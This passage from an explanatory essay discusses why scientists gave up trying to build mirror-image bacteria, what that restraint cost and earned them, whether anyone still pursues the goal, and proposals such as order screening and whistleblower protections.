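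Scientists can test Derda's point safely. Fady told Ireland that it "shouldn't be hard" to check whether the immune system would miss mirror bacteria, and his centre has drawn up a list of low-risk experiments. Evidence that immune systems respond well to such bacteria would weaken the case for restraint considerably, though it would not address the ecological worry. Esvelt, however, told Ornes that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis of catastrophe, and he thinks the work should stop, perhaps indefinitely.

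The disagreement is narrower than the quotations suggest. At the Washington workshop, Ellington himself suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. The critics mostly object to the timing and breadth of restrictions, and none of those quoted here wants to build a mirror bacterium. They are therefore unlikely to make one, though they might reject limits on the earlier steps.

### What stopping cost and what it earned

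The authors gave up the chance to be first to create mirror-image bacteria, a goal that was distant, uncertain and expensive. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and co-author, told Stanford University that an attempt would cost about $500 million and that nobody had yet organised one. Few laboratories were pursuing the goal, so a team that stopped had little reason to fear that a rival would soon succeed.

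An example with invented numbers shows how much the distance from success matters. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of making the first mirror cell after 15 years of work. If it discounts future rewards at 5% a year, a prize of 1 unit of credit is worth about 0.05 today. If other people's advances later make success almost certain within a year, the prize will be worth about 0.95. The penalty needed to deter the laboratory from breaking its commitment would then be about 20 times larger.

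The scientists who gave up trying to build mirror-image bacteria also gained recognition, with a paper in *Science* and worldwide press coverage. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who took no part, told Zimmer that sharing the conclusions and calling for public discussion was "a role model of responsible science". Scientists seldom get so much credit for deciding not to do an experiment. Adamala is listed first on the paper only because the names are in alphabetical order, but she was prominent in the coverage because she had given up her own project.

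Nothing suggests that the authors stopped in order to get this credit, and several of them describe the discovery as a shock. The credit probably made stopping easier, though, and it will be hard for others to get. A laboratory that abandons mirror cells in 2035 will be following an established norm, which rarely attracts attention. The Purdue chemists who gave the first warning in 1992 received very little credit, at a time when no one was close enough to making mirror cells for the warning to matter.

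The authors also kept most of their research. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) credited Adamala and her colleague Aaron Engelhart with a first, SpudCell, about 18 months after she had publicly given up the chance to be first to make a mirror-image cell. Glass called SpudCell "dazzling" in the *New York Times*. Scientists give up far less by waiting if they can still be first on a related problem than if their whole programme has to stop.

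The research that remains open may gradually make the restraint harder to keep. In Singapore, the Harvard geneticist George Church, one of the 38 authors, named SpudCell and work from his own laboratory as two advances that bring mirror life closer, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). He and his co-authors had deliberately left such work unrestricted, for good reasons, and that policy persuaded scientists to accept the restraint. But each advance makes mirror bacteria easier to create, which increases the temptation to create them.

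No team has yet had to hold back when it had the means to succeed and a rival close behind. The bird flu researchers paused after finishing their main experiments, and the biologists who gave up mirror cells did so long before they could have made one. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company that promises its mirror life is perfectly contained and says "trust us". Endy worries that a single group or country might "take a unilateral run at it" and call those who hold back chicken. The chance to publish a prominent paper about stopping would give neither much reason to stop.

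According to Internazionale, participants at the Singapore meeting noted that no economic or strategic interests were yet influencing lobbyists or governments. That is a good reason to make rules early. It also means the restraint has so far held without opposition from anyone who expected to profit from mirror life.

### Whether anyone is still trying

Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted, and that they were "not aware of any scientists" who still had that long-term goal. Ireland reported in February 2026 that the authors still believed nobody was actively pursuing it. In an editor's note added to an article in September 2025, Nautilus reported only that "some of the researchers" who had considered making mirror organisms had stopped.

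The authors are well placed to know, because the field was small and they include several of its former leaders. They also come from many countries, including China, where the national science foundation had paid for major projects in mirror biology. No published account seems to contradict them. But they are reporting what colleagues say and publish, and nobody has inspected laboratories or audited grants to confirm it. Public statements can be misleading, as when He Jiankui urged caution in his talks while his secret trial was under way.

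A scientist's goal is also difficult to observe. Zhu describes his ribosome work as legitimate drug research and Adamala describes it as a dangerous step, but the experiments are the same either way. A scientist could give up the stated aim of making a mirror cell and continue every experiment that leads towards one without breaking a promise. The claim that nobody is pursuing mirror life could therefore remain true until a team that has all the parts decides to put them together.

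A project that needed anything like $500 million would be hard to hide completely, at least outside a state programme, because it would require many staff, suppliers and financial backers. Hiding it becomes easier as the work gets cheaper. Church, quoted in Noema, thinks somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already begin from published work, although most experts put success one to three decades away. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many officials and scientists at first considered self-regulation sufficient. After her team described plausible scenarios, many of the experts decided that existing controls were not enough.

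Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image ingredients, and the Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. These checks could reveal a project before it succeeded. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help after an accident, but it could reveal a breach only after someone had made the organism.

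People inside a project would know much earlier, and Church wants the rules to encourage them to report it. He wants severe penalties, up to prison, for anyone who creates mirror life. He also proposed psychological screening of researchers in the field, which Internazionale considers more debatable. Of these measures, reporting might do the most good, because the scientists who learned of He Jiankui's plans had no obvious place to report them. The Singapore organisers intend to publish their recommendations within months.
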